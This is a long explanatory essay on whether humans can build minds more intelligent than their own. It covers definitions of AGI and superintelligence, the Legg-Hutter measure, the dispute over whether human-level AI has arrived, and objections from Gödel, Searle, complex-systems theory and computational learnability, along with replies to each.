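# Can humans build minds more intelligent than their own? Computing power, simulation, and the objections from imagination and creativity

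## What it would mean to surpass human intelligence

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of machine intelligence that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing's. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. Human-level AI, usually seen as a step towards superintelligence, has since become a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after human-level AI.

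Whether people can build a mind more intelligent than their own depends on three questions. The first is whether such a mind is possible at all, given what minds and computers are. The second is how much computation would produce one, and what kind of simulation, if any. The third is whether the methods that AI companies use today are enough. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A person may think that superintelligence is possible, since brains are physical objects, and also think that no chatbot will ever become superintelligent. Even a proof that superintelligence is possible would not establish how much computation it requires.

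### Networks, training and FLOP

Nearly all the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation, done in layers, that turns one list of numbers (such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of words) into another. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The next layer takes the results as its input. The weights are most of the network's parameters, and large models have many billions of them.

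A training program, rather than a person, sets the parameters. It runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this a great many times with more examples.

A large language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, reason and act, for instance by running software. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

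Researchers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. People often confuse the two, but they differ in the same way as distance and speed. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

### Three things people mean by simulation

In brain emulation, researchers would scan a particular brain and run a model of it detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The approach is attractive because nobody would have to understand intelligence to copy it. The hard parts are making the scan and knowing how much of the biology the model can leave out.

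Another approach would be to re-run evolution on a computer, simulating a population of creatures with nervous systems and letting the successful ones reproduce with variations until an intelligent one appeared. This would require neither a brain scan nor a theory of intelligence, but it would take enough computing power to simulate every lineage, including those that never became intelligent.

The third use of simulation is to build an environment for a system to learn in, such as a game, a physics engine or a mock-up of an office's software. The system acts there and is trained by reinforcement learning. Only the environment is simulated, and the learner is an ordinary neural network. AI developers already do this, whereas emulating a human brain and re-running evolution up to human intelligence remain proposals. An objection to one of these three uses often doesn't apply to another. For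 example, the philosopher John Searle's complaint that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet is a worry about copied brains. It doesn't apply to a system learning chess, because chess played inside a computer is still chess.

### Where the thresholds lie

The lower threshold is human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence). Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because a system that generalises poorly can still score well on a known task after enough training. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* discusses both and fairly criticises people who rank humans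 against machines for seldom saying which measure they mean. The choice matters because a system that had practised every office job for the equivalent of a thousand years might pass OpenAI's test and do badly on Chollet's.

Bostrom's standard definition sets the upper threshold at an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". His book distinguishes three forms of such an intellect.

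- Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would finish ten years of thinking in under four days.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they vastly outperform any cognitive system that exists now.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, in the way that people are better at it than chimpanzees. Extra time would not get a chimpanzee to algebra.

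Genewein and colleagues set a more concrete and very high bar. They compare the machine with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence reliably does better than that on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 10,000 experts, that means beating 100,000 person-years of work within a year. They limit the technology to 2010 because people who could use any technology could first build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and then no machine would ever count as superhuman. A system that only matched human experts across the board would fall between the two thresholds that Genewein and colleagues set.

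### A formula for intelligence

Behind the DeepMind definitions stands a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of them also co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, published in 2007. In words, the intelligence of an agent is its average success across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

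Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all computable environments, each of which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum.

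No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate a machine's exact score. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the measure as a guide rather than literally. It gives them a continuum with a theoretical top, an agent called AIXI that maximises the score and that no computer could run in full.

The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, so the choice of language can change which agent ranks as more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, and their shortest programs are 3 bits and 10 bits long, which gives weights of 1/8 and 1/1024. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. The weighted sums are about 0.113 for A and 0.063 for B, so A ranks higher. But a language with a shortcut for the second environment could swap the two program lengths. A would then score about 0.013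 and B about 0.113, even though neither agent had changed. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference in shortest program length has a limit, but that limit may be large.

### Four test cases

A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, and a chess engine is far better at chess. Neither comes near any of the thresholds, because each is good at only one thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that even the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

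A research institute with a few hundred scientists, a library and a division of labour can do things that none of the scientists could do alone, so it surpasses the median person. But it is not a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires vastly outperforming every existing cognitive system, including existing institutes. It also falls well short of DeepMind's benchmark of tens of thousands of experts. "More intelligent than humans" could therefore mean better than any one person or better than people working together, and a machine might achieve the first years before the second. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* calls the comparison a category error because human intelligence comes from cooperation. That is a good reason to reject comparisons with one isolated person, but it does not apply to definitions that compare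 machines with groups of people working together.

The AI systems of 2026 can do things the median person cannot. Genewein and colleagues list, among other results, a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean (a language that lets a computer check each step), and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But these systems do not retain what they learn while being used. Bostrom says in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that working with them is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". As with agents A and B, whether such a system has reached human level depends on how much weight is given to proving theorems and how much to memory.

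### The objection that there is no scale

Some people think the question itself is confused. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues on his site, The Technium, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI is far better than us at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do.

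The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more surprising version of the argument, because he defends IQ. In a 2022 exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so statisticians can extract a common factor. But he points out that cars with better engines also tend to have better sound systems, and nobody would design a supervehicle by extrapolating from the overall rating in a consumer magazine. Simple programs were already beating people on components of IQ tests in the 1970s, but this didn't help them drive a car. Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers, a bundle of abilities that people can imagine but that doesn't correspond to any single mechanism.

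Chilson and Schwitzgebel probably make the argument most carefully. Someone could sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight each type and compute an AI system's total score, but they argue that another set of types and weights, about as plausible, will always give a very different result. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, sometimes within a single field, in a pattern that no person shows.

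The objection is right about mixed profiles, but it does not show that no machine could be more intelligent than people. In the earlier example, an agent C that earns 0.95 in both environments would score about 0.120 under either language, beating A and B both times. A system that is ahead on every item comes first in every weighted average, provided that no weight is negative. The choice of weights matters only when each side is ahead somewhere. The objection therefore seriously weakens the idea of a sharp human-level mark, but does much less damage to the idea of superintelligence, which by definition is ahead almost everywhere. People can still disagree about what counts as "almost" and which tasks matter.

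Aaronson's reply to Pinker comes to much the same thing without the arithmetic. What happens, he asks, when devices can do everything important that people do, and do it much better? He adds that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have mocked the general-purpose computer in Pinker's style, as an absurd bundle of letter-writing, music, bookkeeping and calculation. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the point with animals, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*: animal intelligence is no single number either, and humans still leave chimpanzees far behind. There is even a parody, which AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes with relish, on the impossibility of machines larger than people. (Larger in height, in volume or in weight? And people vary so much.)

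Pinker also told Aaronson that each task under "everything" can be very hard, that predictions about driving, including his own, had been wrong, and that the successes came from engineering aimed at a particular problem. In 2026 he added that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will surpass people. The comparison between the two models is hard to deny, and it shows that ranking can make sense without a scale. The conclusion that later models will surpass people is weaker, because each model could beat its predecessor at nearly everything and still trail people at some stubborn set of tasks. Whether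 that happens is an empirical question about machines, which analyzing the word "intelligence" can't settle.

The objection still fully applies to graphs of intelligence. If one mind is ahead of another on every task, we can rank them, but we can't tell how far apart they are. To say that intelligence is growing exponentially, or that it equals the logarithm of the resources behind a model (as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written), one needs a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* points out that nobody has justified assuming such a scale. Much of the wider disagreement over AI may start here. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* (2025) describes researchers who look at the same data and see either one capacity rising or many separate improvements, depending on what they already think intelligence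 is.

### Has human-level AI arrived?

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, that it does. They define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). In their view, it does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or a body.

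Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, lists its three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues argue that the leading models have reached the first two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Johnson also mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges identified the model GPT-4.5 as human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

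One criticism of the commentary concerns its definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story fairly pointed out that the commentary dismisses the demand for motor skills as human-centred bias, although its own definition is human-centred. Genewein and colleagues use a very similar threshold but reach the opposite verdict, that current models are superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

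Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the empirical case against the commentary in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and that test scores are poor evidence of it because developers train for the tests. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert questions, shows how hard such scores are to interpret. Its makers removed every question that a leading model could answer, so early scores were bound to be low. OpenAI's o1 scored 8 per cent in early 2025, and by the time the exam appeared in *Nature*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 38.3 per cent. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* attributes the rise to better exam technique. It could equally reflect better models, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

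Quattrociocchi and colleagues have better evidence in a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back, while the models tended to give a confident answer even if the input included a warning about the uncertainty. Counting right answers would miss this difference in judgement. Their claim that models struggle with long chains of reasoning looks weaker now, given the mathematics and programming results that Genewein and colleagues report from later in the year.

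Other critics object to any inference from behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, uses the old example of a look-up table big enough to store a reply to every possible input, which would pass any typed test without understanding anything. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks it circular to judge language models by their humanlike text when engineers built them to produce it. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that we know these models work by statistically predicting text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need to mention intelligence. He would want to see behaviour that this mechanism cannot explain.

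Vannacci's standard is too strict. Any machine's behaviour follows from its mechanism, however capable the machine is, and people would fail the same test if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing how a network was trained is also very different from knowing how it works inside. Maudlin's table is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the right outputs don't prove thought. But it doesn't limit what a machine can do. If a machine designs a better drug than any research institute can, the drug works whether or not the machine is intelligent.

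Consciousness is a separate question for the same reason. None of the definitions above mentions experience, and the Legg-Hutter formula contains only environments, actions and rewards. A machine could outperform the researchers in every field without feeling anything, or it could have some kind of inner life and be bad at mathematics, as is presumably true of most animals.

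## Whether a computer could do what a brain does

The main argument that a machine could match the human mind has three premises. It comes from physics and does not depend on how well current AI systems perform.

1. The brain is a physical system, and intelligent behaviour results from the physical processes in it.
2. For any physical process there is a computation that reproduces it, to whatever accuracy matters.
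3. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
4. Therefore a universal computer with the right program can match what a brain does.

"Whatever accuracy matters" need not be very high. Brains are warm and noisy, and people remain themselves through a mild fever, two cups of coffee and the steady loss of brain cells. A copy's errors would only need to be about as small as the disturbances a brain already tolerates. "Enough time and memory", however, could mean almost any amount. Writing down the full quantum state of n particles, each with two possible states, takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, and a brain has vastly more than 300 particles. So nobody proposes to simulate a brain this way on an ordinary computer. The hope is that a much coarser description would behave the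 same.

The conclusion is only that a suitable program exists. It gives no hint of how to find one.

### Universal computers

In 1936, before electronic computers existed, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a long paper tape divided into squares. The machine reads one square at a time. For each symbol it may find, and each internal state it may be in, a fixed table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Turing then described a single machine of this kind that could imitate all the others. Its tape holds another machine's rule table, written out in symbols, together with that machine's input, and it works through the table step by step. This is computational universality, and it is the reason why a phone can be a calculator, a chess opponent and a typewriter without anyone rewiring it. (Turing's tape never runs out and a phone's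 memory does, but one can always add memory.)

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a universal Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a fixed procedure with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove it, because "fixed procedure" is an informal idea. But mathematicians have defined the idea exactly in several very different ways, and these definitions all give the same set of functions.

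Some problems are non-computable, meaning that no Turing machine can solve them. One is determining whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program, the checker, could do this. One could then write a contrary program that takes the text of a program, uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so the checker cannot exist. If a brain's behaviour depended on solving non-computable problems, the second premise would be false.

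The Church-Turing thesis doesn't rule that out, because it concerns people who follow procedures. It doesn't apply to storms, or to brains doing something other than following a procedure.

### Deutsch's physical version

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed as a principle of physics that every finite physical system "can be perfectly simulated by a universal model computing machine". By a perfect simulation he meant that, with the right program, no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the original system. If the original behaves randomly, the computer must produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

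This requirement is so strong that Turing's machine does not meet it in classical physics. A classical particle can be at any of a continuum of positions, but the possible finite inputs on a tape can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a Turing machine can only approximate the particle. To meet the requirement, Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that, given the interactions physicists know of, it could simulate every finite physical system. A quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can, though it does some tasks faster. An ordinary computer would therefore be enough for the argument about brains, as long as a close approximation is acceptable and speed doesn't matter.

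Deutsch concluded in a 2012 essay that human-level AI "must be possible", because a general-purpose computer can emulate in arbitrarily fine detail whatever the laws of physics require objects to do (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012). But he thought AI researchers had made no progress in six decades, because they lacked a philosophical account of how minds create new explanations.

In a passage from the full essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *link david deutsch on why we dont have agi yet*, Deutsch writes that universality was a guess until he "proved it" in the 1980s. His 1985 paper claims less. In it he gives the principle the same standing as the conservation of energy, which experiments support only indirectly, through the theories that obey it. He also allows that nature could, without contradiction, have contained devices that compute what no Turing machine can. So the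 second premise is about as secure as our physics, which is very secure, but it isn't a logical truth.

*Why no AGI?* (2015), a Conscious Entities blog post on Deutsch's essay, suggests that if the brain does it, it seems natural that a machine must be able to do it. This argument relies on much less physics than Deutsch's, but it also establishes less, because the machine might have to be made of something other than computer chips.

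Someone who believes that a non-physical soul does the thinking can reject the first premise and needs no further objection. The critics below don't argue this way.

### The objection from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that minds are more than machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued the same. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof so explicit that a computer could check any proof in them. Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation) and can handle simple arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove.

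He did it by constructing an arithmetical statement, usually called G, that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system contained a proof of G, it could also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof takes only simple arithmetic. The system would then have proved both G and its opposite, which is a contradiction. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

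Lucas then needs two more steps. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* quotes the first, that a machine must be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system", and so every consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a G of its own that it cannot produce as true. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) itself opposes the argument. The other step is that we can see that G is true. Whatever machine someone offers as a model of the mind, then, a mind can do something that the machine can't. Penrose carried this into physics. If mathematical insight is not computable, he reasoned, some process in the brain must be non-computable too, and he looked for it in a future theory that unites quantum mechanics and gravity. That directly contradicts the second premise. (Penrose, as it happens, was the Fellow who communicated Deutsch's 1985 paper to the Royal Society.)

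The weak point is the claim that we can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that about itself too. To conclude that G is true, one must also know that the system is consistent. We can be fairly confident of this for a simple textbook system, but Lucas needs it for a system that captures everything he could ever work out by reasoning, and nobody can establish the consistency of their own reasoning. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if Lucas were a machine, he would be unable to prove his own consistency, just as he is now. Feeling sure doesn't help much either. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, felt sure of his axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

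Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Other people can see that it is true and can assert it without contradiction. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than other people.

A thinking machine also need not reason like a consistent formal system. A language model does exact arithmetic on its parameters, but the sentences it writes contain errors and contradictions, much as people's do, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what an inconsistent reasoner can assert. Even a consistent machine that could not prove its own Gödel sentence could still prove every theorem mathematicians have ever cared about.

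A milder suggestion is that the brain is a quantum computer. This would make it harder to simulate on an ordinary computer, perhaps enormously so, but not impossible, since ordinary computers can compute every function that quantum computers can. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that he and most researchers in his field did not think that quantum computation, or unknown physics beyond it, was a plausible source of the brain's unique abilities.

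### Searle on simulation and understanding

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle raised an objection about what we may infer from the conclusion. Someone who accepts all three premises can also accept his objection.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back other characters. The rulebook is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. In his view, a program only moves symbols around according to their shape, and this can't give them meaning. He thought that brains produce understanding through their biological powers, and that a simulated brain would contain only a description of those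 powers.

Searle thought that thinking machines were possible. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes him as saying that our bodies with our brains are machines. In his view, an artificial device with the right physical powers could understand, but not merely by running a program.

Searle denies that the room understands, but he stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. Like Maudlin's look-up table, the room therefore sets no limit on what a machine can do, though it bears on whether we would owe the machine any consideration. Because the room's answers never break down, it doesn't support the predictions some people draw from Searle, such as that a system without understanding must break down on unfamiliar problems.

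A popular reply holds that the man in the room is only a component, like a computer's processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that he would still not understand Chinese even if he memorised the rulebook. Rapaport argues separately that a copy of a process can be the real thing when the process consists in handling information, just as a simulated abacus really does add. The dispute is then over whether understanding is more like adding or more like digestion, and no experiment proposed so far would settle it.

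Searle also complained that the computer is only the latest metaphor for the mind, after steam engines and telegraph systems. Deutsch answers that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics. This is a good answer as far as behaviour goes, but it doesn't answer the Chinese room argument, because a perfect simulation in Deutsch's sense is one with the right inputs and outputs, which Searle had already granted.

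### The objection from complex systems

Even if some program could match a brain, somebody would still have to produce it. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody ever will, because AI equal to human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". The book's second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps this core argument.

They divide the world into logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, and complex systems. In a complex system, the parts depend on one another, several forces act at once, energy keeps flowing through, the range of possible states changes, and behaviour depends on context. Human intelligence comes from such a system, a human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. Computers run algorithms, which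 implement mathematical models, so without an adequate model, no amount of computing power will reproduce intelligence.

The formal part of the argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over many separate cases. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the mean wealth across many gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a gambler who wins as often as he loses multiplies his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. After 100 rounds the mean of a £100 stake is about £13,150, but the typical gambler has 52 pence, so the mean is a very poor guide to what any one gambler will have.

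Machine learning has a related weakness. Training finds parameters that work well on examples. The usual mathematical guarantee that they will also work on new cases assumes that those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that this assumption never holds for intelligence, because human life keeps producing situations that the past did not determine.

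They also answer the argument from physics. They say that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that even if it is true, a simulation needs the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, plus an environment that constantly exchanges energy and information with the brain. We have no way to obtain these. An exact simulation of one brain would also produce just one possible course of events and would not predict what an open environment will do. They explicitly do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known". This is a large concession, because it means that a program equal to a human mind may well exist and that the dispute is over whether anybody could arrive at it.

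William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, reviewed the first edition and found that its argument uses "cannot" in two senses: that no known mathematics can model complex systems, and that no possible mathematics could. The book's conclusion depends on the second claim, but its argument supports only the first. A proof of mathematical impossibility looks like Turing's, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a program could check whether any other program stops. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. At the decisive point he finds an appeal to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would come. He also notes that, according to an expert work on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite, "complex systems are algorithmic".

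Rapaport's other main criticism is that they set the wrong target by requiring a nearly perfect emulation of the human brain and nervous system, while most AI researchers want a machine that gets similar results by any means. Nobody has a perfect model of the world. We get by with models that leave most things out, and we make mistakes. A self-driving car can likewise be good enough without a mathematical proof that it will never crash, as long as it crashes less than we do.

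This second criticism seems to me the stronger of the two in substance, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say something that strengthens it: human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and this is what intelligence is. Brains do this without a complete mathematical model of their surroundings, so an adequate response evidently doesn't require one. Brains also evolved without any model of the brain. Engineers have no equations for language, yet they train neural networks that write it. Every real brain follows only one course of events, just as a simulated brain would. A simulated physicist would be useful if she did good physics, whether or not she predicted the weather or the original physicist's thoughts.

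The point about changing distributions is more serious, because learning systems do get worse when conditions change. But having no guarantee that they will perform well in new conditions doesn't mean they will fail, and people have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words or symbols that are not in their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since nearly every long paragraph that a chatbot reads or writes is new. If they mean new *kinds* of problem, the prediction is reasonable to test, though a proof of impossibility would have made testing unnecessary. They concede that the flaws they find in popular AI benchmarks do not prove the impossibility thesis.

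### Is it feasible to learn a mind from data?

A theorem shows that a neural network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, if the layer has enough units. So if intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can approximate it. But as Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training on a finite amount of data would find them.

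van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that it would not, in any realistic amount of time. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a human-like program is possible in principle. They add, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

Their result concerns tractability. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a problem of size 100 takes 100² steps (10,000), a computer finishes at once. If it takes 2^100 steps (about 1.3 × 10^30), a machine that did 10^18 steps a second would need 40,000 years. Many problems are known to be "NP-hard", meaning that a fast general method for any one of them would give fast methods for thousands of others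 for which people have sought such methods and failed. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast general method for NP-hard problems exists, though nobody has proved it.

The result does not require human thought to be intractable. Cognitive scientists generally assume that the brain's computations finish in a realistic time, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this thesis. In their account, a human-like program may run quickly and still take far too long to find.

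They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it, b. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all available behaviours, B_s is the set of those that a human might display in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of pure guessing. The extra term ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 4 of 16 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and a program that succeeds 26 per cent of the time might be good enough. Dr. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.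 Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. van Rooij and colleagues suppose that there is a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, since the promise excludes anything in between. If it doesn't, there is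 almost certainly no perfect program. A fast learning method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method exists.

They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys", which differ from people in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a tractable way to make the pieces and join them would be a tractable way to make the whole.

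### Guerzhoy's criticism

The relabelling is a problem because it gives D two meanings, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal account, but in the proof it is *any* distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance are unrelated to human behaviour, so a method that learned human behaviour well might fail on them, in which case the contradiction would not arise. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, and computer scientists have known something close to this since the 1980s.

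To show that the proof must contain a mistake, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. Every step works as before, so the proof now concludes that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

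Human behaviour is far from an arbitrary distribution. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and human sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy doubts that our behaviour contains every hard pattern somewhere, and so is arbitrary enough for the proof, just because we can carry out any algorithm. Our working memory is small, and we do long calculations on paper, where the intermediate steps become part of the data and make learning easier. There is certainly some human behaviour that no machine could learn. If I encrypt a message with a random key that I keep secret, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result, so this is not a defect in machines. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that an interesting part of it is hard to learn.

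I think the criticism succeeds and removes the claimed lower bound on how hard it is to build human-like AI. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's problem easier than the real one in many ways, such as by giving her perfect data and a low pass mark, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work for every possible D. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that people who call human-level AI inevitable need a better reason than that it's possible.

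### Why hard problems often have easy cases

When a problem is NP-hard, every fast method fails on some instances of it (assuming, as nearly everyone believes, that P ≠ NP), but those may not be the instances people care about. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, a standard hard problem in which one must decide whether a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z" can all be true together. If each condition mentions at most two variables, a simple method solves it quickly, however long the list. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. They could not have tried every route. Their methods exploited the structure of the problem and didn't need to work on every possible map.

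A learner does well when its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others, matches the data. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method is better than any other, but one can be far better on a particular kind of problem. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small features everywhere in an image, suit photographs because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere in one. Children presumably have biases that suit human life, since they learn to behave like humans within a few years and from limited experience. Evolution found those biases, but that alone doesn't establish whether engineers can find equally good ones or how much computation the search would take.

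A machine also doesn't have to imitate people to match them. AI-by-Learning is the problem of doing what a human might do, whereas human-level AI and superintelligence are usually defined by success at tasks. For example, a chess engine would be poor at predicting a club player's moves, but it reliably beats the club player.

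## Whether people can build something more intelligent than themselves

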